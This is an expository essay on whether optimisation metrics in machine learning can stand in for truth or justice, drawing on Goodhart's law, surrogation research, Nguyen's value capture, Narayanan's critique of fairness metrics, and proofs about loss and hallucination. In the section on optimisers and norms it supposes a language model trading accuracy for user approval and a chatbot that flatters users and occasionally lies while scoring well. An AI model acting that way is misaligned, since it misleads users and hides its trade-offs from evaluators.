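# Whether optimisation metrics can stand in for truth or justice in machine learning

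## What metrics are and how they come to replace what they measure

In machine learning, a metric is a number that developers compute from a system's outputs to train the system, choose between versions of it or judge it. Two common metrics are accuracy, the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, and loss, a penalty for wrong or improbable predictions. Training makes the loss as small as possible. Other metrics have little to do with prediction. For example, a hospital may count the money a system saves, and a bank may compare its approval rates for men and women.

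People usually use a metric to get something else they want, such as true answers or decisions that treat people justly. Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as truthfulness, health need or fairness. A proxy is a measurable quantity that takes the construct's place. Substitution here means treating a good score on the proxy as if it were the construct itself. This is sometimes harmless and sometimes a serious mistake, and it is hard to tell which.

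Machine learning cannot simply do without metrics, because its usual definition includes one. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) quote Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, which says that a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, according to a performance measure, improves with experience. The measure is therefore the target by design, and somebody has to choose it. The data do not determine whether a half-right answer should earn half a mark, or whether one enormous error is worse than fifty middling ones.

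### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a school district wants its pupils to leave with an education they can use. The district has to go through several stages to turn that goal into a list of pupils who will receive tutoring, and part of the goal can be lost at each stage.

The goal is too vague to work with, so the district first narrows it to a construct, such as "at risk of failing for lack of help". That already excludes a bored pupil who will barely pass. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a similar omission in business, where a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. Nobody can tell from the equations whether the company overlooked the workers or decided to ignore them.

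The next step is to choose the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it might be a failing grade at the end of the year, which is the same for a pupil who failed after a long illness and one who failed after bad teaching. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that institutions mostly collect data for their own administration. Developers therefore predict what the institution happens to record, which explains such choices better than naivety does.

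Labels are entries in records, and they can differ from the outcome they are supposed to report. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case in which researchers searched medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy all came out near the top, though none of them makes sense as a cause of stroke. The researchers didn't have data on who had suffered a stroke, only on who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

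Then the developers pick a loss, commonly the sum of squared errors. Under this loss, a ten-point error on one pupil's mark counts as much as one-point errors on a hundred pupils' marks. That weighting is a view about whose errors matter, although Laufer and colleagues note that developers sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to compute with.

An evaluation metric summarises how well a trained model does on cases it has not seen. The summary holds for the population those cases came from. Liu and colleagues warn that performance figures from one population are a poor guide to another, which is a concern for the many districts that buy their systems from vendors.

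The last step is to set the decision threshold. The model gives each pupil a probability of failing, and the district tutors everyone above some cut-off *t*. The cut-off may depend on the budget, or on a judgement about how bad it is to miss a pupil compared with flagging one needlessly. The risk score does not measure whether tutoring works. One pupil might have a 90% chance of failing without tutoring and 85% with it, while another's chance might fall from 50% to 20%. If *r*₀ is the risk without tutoring and *r*₁ the risk with it, a rule that acts when *r*₀ > *t* favours the first pupil. A rule that acts when *r*₀ − *r*₁ > *t* favours the second, who gains six times as much. Liu and colleagues do not treat the second rule as automatically right, since people may have good reasons to help the neediest first, but a district chooses between the rules even if it never says so.

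Evidence from real early-warning systems in education loosely fits this picture. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's dropout warning system had little or no effect on pupils' success, and a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The two results are hard to compare because the studies differ in the age of the students and the strength of the design. The Georgia trial also tested the advising and the data together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed on their own.

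### Why 90% can be worse than 86%

Accuracy can mislead even when every label is correct. If 100 of 1,000 pupils will fail, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. A model that flags 200 pupils, including 80 of the 100 who will fail, is only 86% accurate.

| | Flags nobody | Flags 200 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pupils caught | 0 | 80 |
| Failing pupils missed | 100 | 20 |
| Passing pupils flagged needlessly | 0 | 120 |
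| Correct predictions | 900 | 860 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The model that flags nobody wins on accuracy and is useless. Only the other one gives the school anybody to help.

Compared with flagging nobody, each failing pupil caught adds one correct prediction and each needless flag removes one. Flagging a group therefore raises accuracy only if more than half the group will fail, and here 40% will. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed pupil and a needless flag, but hardly anyone running a school believes they are equally bad. Suppose that missing a pupil is *k* times as bad as a needless flag. The total harm, measured in needless flags, is then 100*k* if the school flags nobody and 20*k* + 120 if it uses the other model, so the other model is better whenever *k* is above 1.5. With the same weighting, and if the probabilities are trustworthy, the school should flag a pupil whose chance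 of failing exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), which is one half when *k* is 1 and one fifth when *k* is 4.

Recall, the share of failing pupils that a model finds, would reveal this mistake, since it is 0% for the first model and 80% for the second. But a model that flags all 1,000 pupils has a recall of 100% and is no help either. The value of *k* has to come from somebody's judgement about pupils and tutoring, not from a metric.

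### Four substitutions

Four versions of the substitution turn up again and again:

- Agreement with labels passes for truth. A quiz with a popular misconception in its answer key gives full marks to the chatbot that repeats the misconception.
- A recorded outcome passes for the construct. A police department buys a model that predicts arrests and talks about it as a model that predicts crime.
- A fairness criterion, meaning a statistical condition on predictions or errors across groups, passes for justice. A lender approves equal shares of men and women and calls its lending just, although the loans ruin both alike.
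- Efficiency passes for a justified allocation. A transplant programme gives each organ to whoever will gain the most years of life, and offers the total number of years as its whole answer to the patients it passed over.

Better evidence can expose a faulty answer key or show how far arrests differ from crimes. It helps the lender and the transplant programme less, because both may already have accurate numbers and still have to decide whether equal approval rates, or years of life, are what they owe people.

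Laufer and colleagues observe that when developers do build fairness into the mathematics, they often enter it as a constraint, a condition that any acceptable solution must meet, while the system maximises something else. A constraint gives no reason to prefer one acceptable solution over another, and the solution that scores highest on what the system maximises tends to only just meet it. A property developer who maximises profit but must include some rent-stabilised flats will include the minimum. A fairness constraint will likewise tend to produce only as much fairness as the rule demands.

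As a matter of logic, a decision is not justified just because it is optimal. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" in any optimisation problem produces another problem whose optimal solution is the opposite of the first. With enough freedom in setting up the problem, any decision can be made optimal. A well-chosen objective, with reasons behind it, may still be a large part of a justification.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the accountants

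The worry about using measures as targets is much older than its application to machine learning. It is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that moved steadily with it. In most cases, according to Thomas and Uminsky, the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded more generally that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*.

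The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since about 1969, most famously in 1976. He argued that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, school test scores may be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but when they become the goal of teaching they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's idea, that participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that an inference about the system breaks down when the rules change.

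The warning about metrics that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, she wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, researchers whose livelihood depends on countable output change both their behaviour and, more subtly, their idea of what good research is.

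Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for this change of mind, in which managers come to treat the measure as the thing it measures. The usual example is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked this by counting how many products it sold to each. According to the NZ Herald, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank's 2016 earnings report still distinguished the "cross-sell metric" from the strategy. The case can't show how much surrogation contributed, because employees under heavy sales quotas might have opened the accounts while knowing that this wouldn't build relationships.

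*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on whether managers make decisions as though a measure of a strategic aim were the aim itself. The researchers paid some managers on a single measure of the aim and others on several. Those paid on one measure were more inclined to treat it as the aim. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money, so greed does not fully explain it. Choi and colleagues put the tendency down to attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing.

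Later work mostly points the same way. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) had 80 online workers make decisions as managers in a business case. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the company culture was rigid or flexible made no detectable difference, but with 80 people spread over four conditions, that is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter. Performance pay may not be necessary, since the presence of a measure was enough in the experiment behind *Surrogation*. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have that effect.

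### Wrong from the start, or wrong under pressure

Validity gaps and Goodhart failures are different problems, though it is easy to attribute both to Goodhart's law. A validity gap is a difference between a proxy and its construct that exists before anyone optimises the proxy. A Goodhart failure is damage caused by the optimisation itself.

Suppose 100 pupils in the school district need help, but the teachers' records show only 70 of them as failing because the other 30 have passing grades. This is a validity gap. It exists whether or not anyone builds a model, and a model that reproduced the records perfectly would still miss those 30 pupils. Now suppose the state ties funding to the failure rate, and teachers begin to round up borderline marks. A year later, the records show only 40 of 100 equally needy pupils as failing. The omission of these additional 30 pupils is a Goodhart failure.

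Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, explains why proxies so often differ from the goals they stand for and so often become targets. People have to build proxies with limited time and money. Journal editors cannot know, when they accept a study, whether anyone will be able to replicate it, and a test can hold only so many questions. These limits are enough to create a gap between proxy and goal. Competition then makes the proxy a target, which can do damage even if nobody cheats. If laboratories that publish more also train more of the next generation of scientists, quick and careless methods will spread even though no one adopts them on purpose. Training a model involves a similar kind of selection, because the procedure keeps whichever settings score well, including those that do so through some accident of the data.

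The stroke model had a validity gap. Nobody had gamed the billing codes, and fitting them more closely would only have made the model better at detecting people who see doctors. The remedy is better labels, but these would help less at Wells Fargo, where the problem came from pressure to raise the metric.

Often the evidence does not show how much a target has distorted a metric. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target for emergency department waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Thomas and Uminsky present this as gaming, and some hospitals certainly did game the target by making patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. But the 21-point difference does not measure the amount of gaming, because patients and hospitals may have timed the wait differently even before the target existed.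 Without a survey from that earlier period, we cannot tell how much of the difference the target created.

A small initial gap between a metric and its goal also offers little protection. Braganza observes that a proxy may correlate closely with its goal under people's present practices and still be easy to corrupt, because other practices, which nobody has yet had a reason to adopt, would raise the proxy with less effort. Checking a metric against the construct before deployment can therefore reveal a validity gap, but it cannot rule out a Goodhart failure later. The worst case is proxy failure, which has precise mathematical conditions. Raising the proxy further then lowers what it was meant to serve, as when Wells Fargo's cross-selling drove away the customers it was supposed to keep.

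## Philosophical arguments for and against the substitution

### Value capture

The managers in the surrogation experiments acted as if a measure were the aim it stood for. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a wider form of this behaviour and asks what is wrong with it. Value capture happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meet a simplified version of them, usually a number, in an institution or device, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not yet met their fitness trackers' step goals.

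People can use a simple number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff might aim at a step count for three months, then check whether they feel better and drop the target if they don't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. In what he calls application capture, people still describe their values as before, but they let a metric determine how they apply them. An academic may say she cares about understanding but judge each of her papers by its citations. A machine learning team could do the same with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its members might sincerely say they want a truthful model, but always choose between two versions by their benchmark scores.

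Nguyen's main argument for why capture is harmful goes roughly like this:

1. People and groups do better under values that they have adjusted in the light of how life under those values goes.
2. Institutions need metrics that are easy to count and the same everywhere, so they do not fit them to each person or group.
3. Captured people use the metric just as they find it.
4. So capture tends to leave people with values that suit them badly.

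Nguyen's evidence for the benefits of adjustment is partly personal. He was miserable as a rock climber while he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and happy once he started looking for elegant climbs. To show the effect of standard metrics, he cites a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, some specialised in corporate law and others in serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking, and then lost donations and applicants. Nguyen concedes that the schools may only have been responding to bad incentives. The applicants are his clearer example, because most of them seemed to care about the ranking for its own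 sake.

Nguyen's argument works best for values on which people can reasonably differ, such as what to get out of climbing or a legal education. It has much less force against a metric of truth, since the answer to an arithmetic problem should not depend on the temperament of whoever is asking. For justice, the argument may even favour a metric, since few people applying for a benefit would want an official whose standard of fairness came from the official's own experience. Nguyen also worries that explicit values are too crude to contain everything people care about. This would apply to truth and justice as well, but he leaves it to other work.

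Defenders of metrics reply that strangers need simple measures to coordinate and hold one another to account. An applicant with no lawyers in the family can't visit thirty law schools, and a regulator can check an error rate but not a developer's rich conception of safety. Nguyen accepts much of this, calling capture a trade-off that is not always wrong. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he also grants in his 2026 book *The Score* that central control makes coordination possible but reduces autonomy. Still, the reply only defends having a common measure. A regulator can require developers to publish an error rate without anyone treating it as the whole of safety, although the law schools' experience suggests that this is hard once money depends on the number.

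### Objectivity laundering

Capture does more damage when people can't see that somebody has made a choice, and Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from *The Score*, that they often can't. Somebody decides what will count as health or success, a long mechanical calculation follows, and the result looks like a plain fact. People who rely on the result then defer to someone else's values without noticing.

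Sometimes the decision is hidden in one of the numbers used in a calculation. A 1948 cost-benefit analysis for US national parks valued each visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents per day. No measurement could have produced that figure, however sound the rest of the calculation was. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than a present one, is another such number. Spending $1,000 today to receive $1,100 in a year is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below 10%. The weight *k* that the school district gives to a missed pupil is also a number of this kind.

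Nguyen also describes an "objectivity bait and switch", in which people replace a contested quality with a simpler one that is objective. Scales measure weight objectively, but using weight to stand for health is a value judgement. Professional wine scorers taste without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be hard to taste with a peppery steak. This makes their scores more consistent, but it leaves out how well a wine goes with food, which is what many drinkers enjoy most. Winemakers who want high scores have responded by making big, fruity wines that add little to a meal.

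One reply is that writing down a number, such as 12.5 cents, lets people object to it, which they couldn't do when the judgment was a park official's unspoken feeling that visits weren't worth much. On this view, laundering is a fault of presentation that disclosure would cure. Nguyen describes a case that counts against this. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report and a clear warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that most readers ignored the report. Governments became intensely concerned with their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it.

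Nguyen trusts large-scale data most when the quality being measured is stable across contexts, can be counted mechanically and involves no value decision. His example is whether an antibiotic clears an infection. A test of whether a computer program runs would meet this standard well, but a score for "helpfulness" would not. The standard is stricter than it looks, since even judging an antibiotic involves deciding how many side effects are acceptable for a cure.

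### Narayanan's category error

Fairness statistics are easier than most metrics to mistake for what people want, because both are called fairness. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 volume of debates, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues against this substitution. He argues that the fairness of decisions depends on the whole system that produces them, including the officials who read the scores, the chance to appeal and the purpose of the decision. A fairness criterion describes only the algorithm's predictions, which are loosely connected to what happens to people. He calls it "effectively a category error" to conclude from the criterion that the decisions are fair.

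When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants overall, but within any one county the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban ones, a cause nobody could have found by studying the algorithm alone.

Narayanan's best argument is a thought experiment about COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal courts that became notorious when journalists reported a racial disparity in its errors. Suppose the journalists had found no disparity. Would it then be just to jail people before trial because of their scores? One could still object that the state is locking people up for crimes they have not committed, or that defendants can't understand or challenge the score. Narayanan argues that these objections deserve a debate, whether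 or not they succeed, and that a comparison between racial groups is no substitute for it.

A state can wrong a defendant by treating him worse than others like him or by denying him something it owes to everybody. A fairness criterion cannot detect the second wrong if the state denies it to everybody alike. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. A system that mistreats all groups equally can fail this test.

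Narayanan describes a video-interview tool for hiring that gave the same recording a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool that ignored the candidates entirely and chose by lottery would, over many applicants, select about the same share of every group and make errors at about the same rates for each. It would pass an audit of either statistic while giving the employer no information about the applicants.

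Calling the substitution a "category error" is probably too strong. It would be a category error to ask how much Tuesday weighs, but it makes sense to ask whether a risk score is biased against Black defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* suggests a milder criticism. It treats "algorithmic fairness" as a name for debates about when it is fair to use an algorithm in a particular context, not as a special kind of fairness. The mistake is then to draw a conclusion about that whole use from a single part of it.

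A metric that captures only part of truth or justice can still be informative, just as a fever is a reason to examine a patient further even though a normal temperature does not prove good health. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics at best, and never as constraints to satisfy. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny of disparities with some improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias.

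The ban on constraints may go too far. If a large disparity is evidence of a wrong, an institution with little time might sensibly set a limit on disparity and reject any model that exceeds it. The institution would be mistaken, though, to treat every model under the limit as fair.

### Can an optimiser respect a rule?

Two papers from February 2026 locate the trouble in optimisation itself. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that optimising systems cannot respond to norms at all. The main example is a language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to convert such preferences into a single score, and training then pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. A simplified version of the argument is:

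1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some actions as forbidden, however much good they would do by its other standards.
2. Optimisation puts all values on one scale and selects whatever scores highest.
3. On one scale, enough of one value can make up for the loss of any other.
4. So an optimising system treats nothing as forbidden, and cannot respond to norms.

For example, if an accurate answer scores 100 points, Sarma expects the system to replace it with any inaccurate answer that scores 101 by pleasing the user.

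Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, comes to a related view by way of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology leads people to see everything as a resource to order and control. Shakeri's example is a fairness constraint, here a limit on the disparity between two groups:

minimise *L*(θ) subject to *d*(*G*₁, *G*₂) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, *L* for the loss, *d* for the disparity and ε for the limit. Shakeri objects that this puts justice on the same scale as accuracy, when justice might demand a respect for persons that nobody may trade away. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation and does not call such constraints wrong. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, similarly complains that people debating AI and human values rarely question whether values, once precisely defined, are suitable to optimise.

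Shakeri's formula is a good counterexample to the claim that optimisation makes everything tradeable. If ε is 0.05, a model with a disparity of 0.06 is rejected however low its loss. If the developers instead use a penalty and minimise *L* + λ*d*, with λ set to 2, an extra 0.1 of disparity is acceptable whenever it lowers the loss by more than 0.2. Developers who use the constraint can also calculate the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the loss would fall as the limit loosened. But they can know this rate and still keep the limit, just as a person can know exactly what they will lose by keeping a promise and still keep it.

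Shakeri's argument about how ε is chosen is stronger. If developers plot accuracy against disparity and pick the point they prefer, they have made the trade-off themselves before the constraint takes effect.

A designer can also write a duty into the score. Suppose a user's satisfaction adds between 0 and 1 point, and a false statement subtracts 2. The worst true answer then scores 0 and the best false one scores −1, so no amount of satisfaction can make up for a falsehood. Sarma's example depends on letting satisfaction outweigh accuracy, which a designer can prevent.

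This solution runs into difficulty when the system is unsure what is true. An answer that would give 0.9 of satisfaction but has a 10% chance of being false has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which beats a certainly true answer that gives 0.5. The penalty lowers the score of an answer that might be false, but the system can still choose it. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but then every answer with the slightest chance of being false would score minus infinity, and the scores would no longer distinguish a tiny risk from a huge one. Sarma dismisses infinite penalties as unstable, with some reason.

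People who follow absolute rules face the same problem, though. A surgeon who must never kill a patient could not operate if the rule also forbade any risk of death. The natural solution is to set a limit on acceptable risk, and an optimiser can use that limit as a constraint.

Sarma answers that a constraint is only external management. A safety filter blocks what is on its list, while someone who understands a norm can recognise a violation that nobody thought to list. That may be true, but the argument no longer rests on the arithmetic of a single scale. It depends on how well a trained system copes with new cases, and the obvious way to find out is to test it on some. Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the capacity to be governed by norms, but can never conclusively show that a system has it. If so, no test result could count decisively in a machine's favour,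 which is a weakness in a claim about what machines can do.

Sarma also infers too quickly how a system works from how it came about. According to Sarma, maximising an objective determines every step that these models take. Training selected the model's settings for their scores, but the finished model need not use any score when it writes an answer. Sarma makes much the same point in defence of human beings, arguing that evolution selected our ancestors for fitness but produced creatures that carry out particular adaptations rather than maximise fitness. It isn't clear why training could not similarly produce models that don't maximise their objective.

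Evaluators cannot tell from a total score which trade-offs produced it. One chatbot may average 90 by being honest and a little dull, and another by flattering its users and occasionally lying to them. If some trade-offs are forbidden, evaluators have to check for them separately.

Refusing to compare values has dangers too. Narayanan praises a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. People's choices between risks to themselves don't show what they may do to someone else, so the survey can't replace a principle about detention. But in this case, comparing liberty and safety on one scale strongly supported liberty.

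### Accurate about what?

A developer who cared only about accuracy would still have to make value judgements. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy is agreement with a target variable. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but no database records that, so developers use something that is recorded, such as resemblance to people the company has already hired. Whoever chooses this target takes a position, perhaps without meaning to, on what makes an employee good, and every accuracy figure for the model depends on that position.

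Cofone also gives the example of re-arrest, which developers use in place of reoffending. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. The re-arrest rates will be 15% and 7.5%. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate the first group as twice as risky as the second, even though both reoffend at the same rate.

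A complete record of crimes would correct the risk model, because reoffending is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to observe. But no record could settle whether the better employee is the one who sells the most or the one colleagues go to for help. In the employee example, the target stands in for what Cofone calls a "normative fact", meaning a fact about what is good or what someone deserves.

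Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, only a choice between imperfect measures of each. This is partly right. If the target and the data stay fixed, adding a fairness constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on those data, because it only narrows the set of models to choose from. But the loss of accuracy may be negligible. Research on model multiplicity has found that many different models usually reach about the same accuracy, and that some treat groups much more equally than others. And when the target is a bad one, a model that matches it less closely may make better decisions.

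Choosing what to measure does not make accuracy a matter of opinion. A rainfall map is right or wrong about rainfall, even though somebody chose to map rainfall instead of soil.

Acting on a prediction also requires value judgements. Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts the claim has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. The school district faced it when it weighed missed pupils against needless flags. A modeller who reports only the probability and lets the school choose the threshold still makes value judgements, because producing that probability requires choosing a target and a loss function.

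Values are bound to influence machine learning somewhere, so people need a way to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the proposals for doing this into five strategies. The table applies each strategy to a hiring model.

| Strategy | What makes a value's influence legitimate | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | The value is a good one | Equal opportunity may shape the model, but nepotism may not |
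| Consequentialist | It leads to good results | Any value is acceptable if the model still performs well |
| Functionalist | It plays a proper role | Concern about missing good applicants may lower the threshold for an interview |
| Coordinative | It fits what others can expect | Developers follow a published professional standard |
| Systemic | The surrounding institution is sound | Applicants and outside critics can challenge the design |

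Each way of deciding which values may influence a machine learning model has problems. An approach that allows only good values must contend with disagreement in a plural society about which values are good. Engineers who judge results by performance metrics alone can miss harms that the metrics leave out. The functionalist approach, which judges values by the role they play in reasoning, owes much to the philosopher Heather Douglas. She lets values determine how much evidence is enough, but does not let them count directly for or against a claim. Her rule works well for setting thresholds but is less helpful for choosing target variables, because choosing a target changes what the claim is about.

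*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* recommends that any strategy at least produce systems that are adequate in context. A model is good or bad only for a given purpose, with given users, methods and background assumptions. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that measures sentiment in résumés. The tool labels "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and a plain statement of interest in a software job as neutral. It may detect sentiment very accurately, but positive sentiment is a poor reason to hire someone.

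This standard of adequacy is not enough on its own, because a model could be entirely adequate for finding the workers who will accept the lowest pay. The paper acknowledges that some purposes are unacceptable, but judging whether a model is adequate for a purpose does not show whether the purpose is acceptable.

Purposes are also hard to state in advance. Narayanan borrows an argument from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1959 that administrators can't say in general how they weigh, for instance, speed against accuracy. They find out by choosing between actual policies, and the balance they strike in one case may seem wrong in another where speed means giving up more accuracy. If Lindblom is right, an objective that developers fix before anyone has seen its results is a first guess, and they should expect to revise it.

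### What argument can and cannot settle

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a good score guarantees a just or truthful result, and philosophers can construct one, such as the hiring lottery, without collecting any data. Anyone who infers truth or justice from a metric therefore needs a further premise that connects the two in that case. Philosophers can also identify questions that better data would not settle, such as whether a state may detain people for what they might do.

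Philosophical argument cannot establish how often the connecting premise is true. Nguyen treats whether value capture occurs as an empirical question. It is also an empirical question whether warnings printed beside a metric change how people use it, and whether a trained model follows a rule in situations its developers never foresaw. A flaw in a metric does not show that people should stop using it, because the alternative is usually somebody's judgement, which can be worse. Narayanan admits that traditional interviews are not very effective in hiring either.

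## Mathematical results on truth: what low loss and high accuracy guarantee

For some scores, mathematicians can prove what a good result guarantees, but the guarantee usually falls short of truth.

### Honest probabilities about text

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train it to predict each word in a huge body of writing, the corpus, from the words before it. They usually penalise its predictions using cross-entropy loss, which is −log *q* when the model gave probability *q* to the word that came next. This loss is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

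Suppose a source makes statement A with probability *p* and statement B otherwise, and the model gives A probability *q*. The average loss is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

and its slope is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). The loss falls while *q* is below *p* and rises once *q* is above it, so the lowest loss comes from reporting exactly *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe. Squared error, (*q* − 1)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, is proper too. Absolute error is not. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects an absolute error of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*, and does best by announcing that rain is certain.

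Minimising a proper loss also tends to produce calibration, which means that of the cases given probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. Calibrated predictions can still fail to distinguish positive cases from negative ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet.

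The source a language model learns to predict is its corpus, not the world. Suppose 70% of the corpus's statements on some point repeat a falsehood. A model that gives the falsehood probability 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. A more truthful model, which gives it probability 0.1, has a loss of 1.643. Minimising loss therefore favours the first model, and training on more text of the same kind will only hold its estimate more firmly at 0.7.

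But the model doesn't have to give the falsehood probability 0.7 in every context. Suppose three quarters of the statements come from forums, where 90% repeat the falsehood, and one quarter from textbooks, where 10% do. The overall share is still 70%, but a model that gives the falsehood probability 0.9 in forum text and 0.1 in textbook text lowers its loss to 0.325. Low loss therefore requires learning which sources tend to repeat the falsehood, and a user who trusts textbooks can ask for a textbook answer. But all these numbers would be the same if the forums were right and the textbooks wrong, so the loss can't show which source is reliable.

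### Errors from a corpus without errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training corpus contains none. They accept that models also pick up falsehoods from their corpora. The paper is about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce with apparent confidence. In one of its examples, a model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although it had been told to answer only if it knew.

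Some programs never make such errors. One that always outputs "I don't know" is safe, and so is one that copies out random passages from an error-free corpus. Neither is a good statistical model of language, however, and the proof concerns programs that are. It converts the task of generating text into the task of judging whether a text is valid:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The corpus contains only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.
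2. Set a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the source of the corpus and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
3. Let the model take the quiz by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors.
4. Compare the model's mistakes on the quiz with its mistakes in generating text.

If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz. Each wrong acceptance therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to the quiz's misclassification rate. If the model wrongly rejects valid texts, it has given each of them a low probability. But a calibrated model must put about as much total probability on its low-probability texts as the source does. The valid texts among them can absorb little of this if there are far more errors than valid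 texts, so most of it goes to errors. The result is

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the probability that the source gives them.

For a person whose birthday the corpus never mentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong, ignoring abstention (declining to answer) for now. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but every valid item incorrectly, so its misclassification rate is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

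The bound is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid answers. On a true-or-false question, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice, which they illustrate with an old type of model that uses only the previous two words. After "completely out of", the model cannot use the earlier "She" or "He" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

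The other condition is a small δ, which cross-entropy training tends to produce. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will have no such excess once its loss reaches a minimum.

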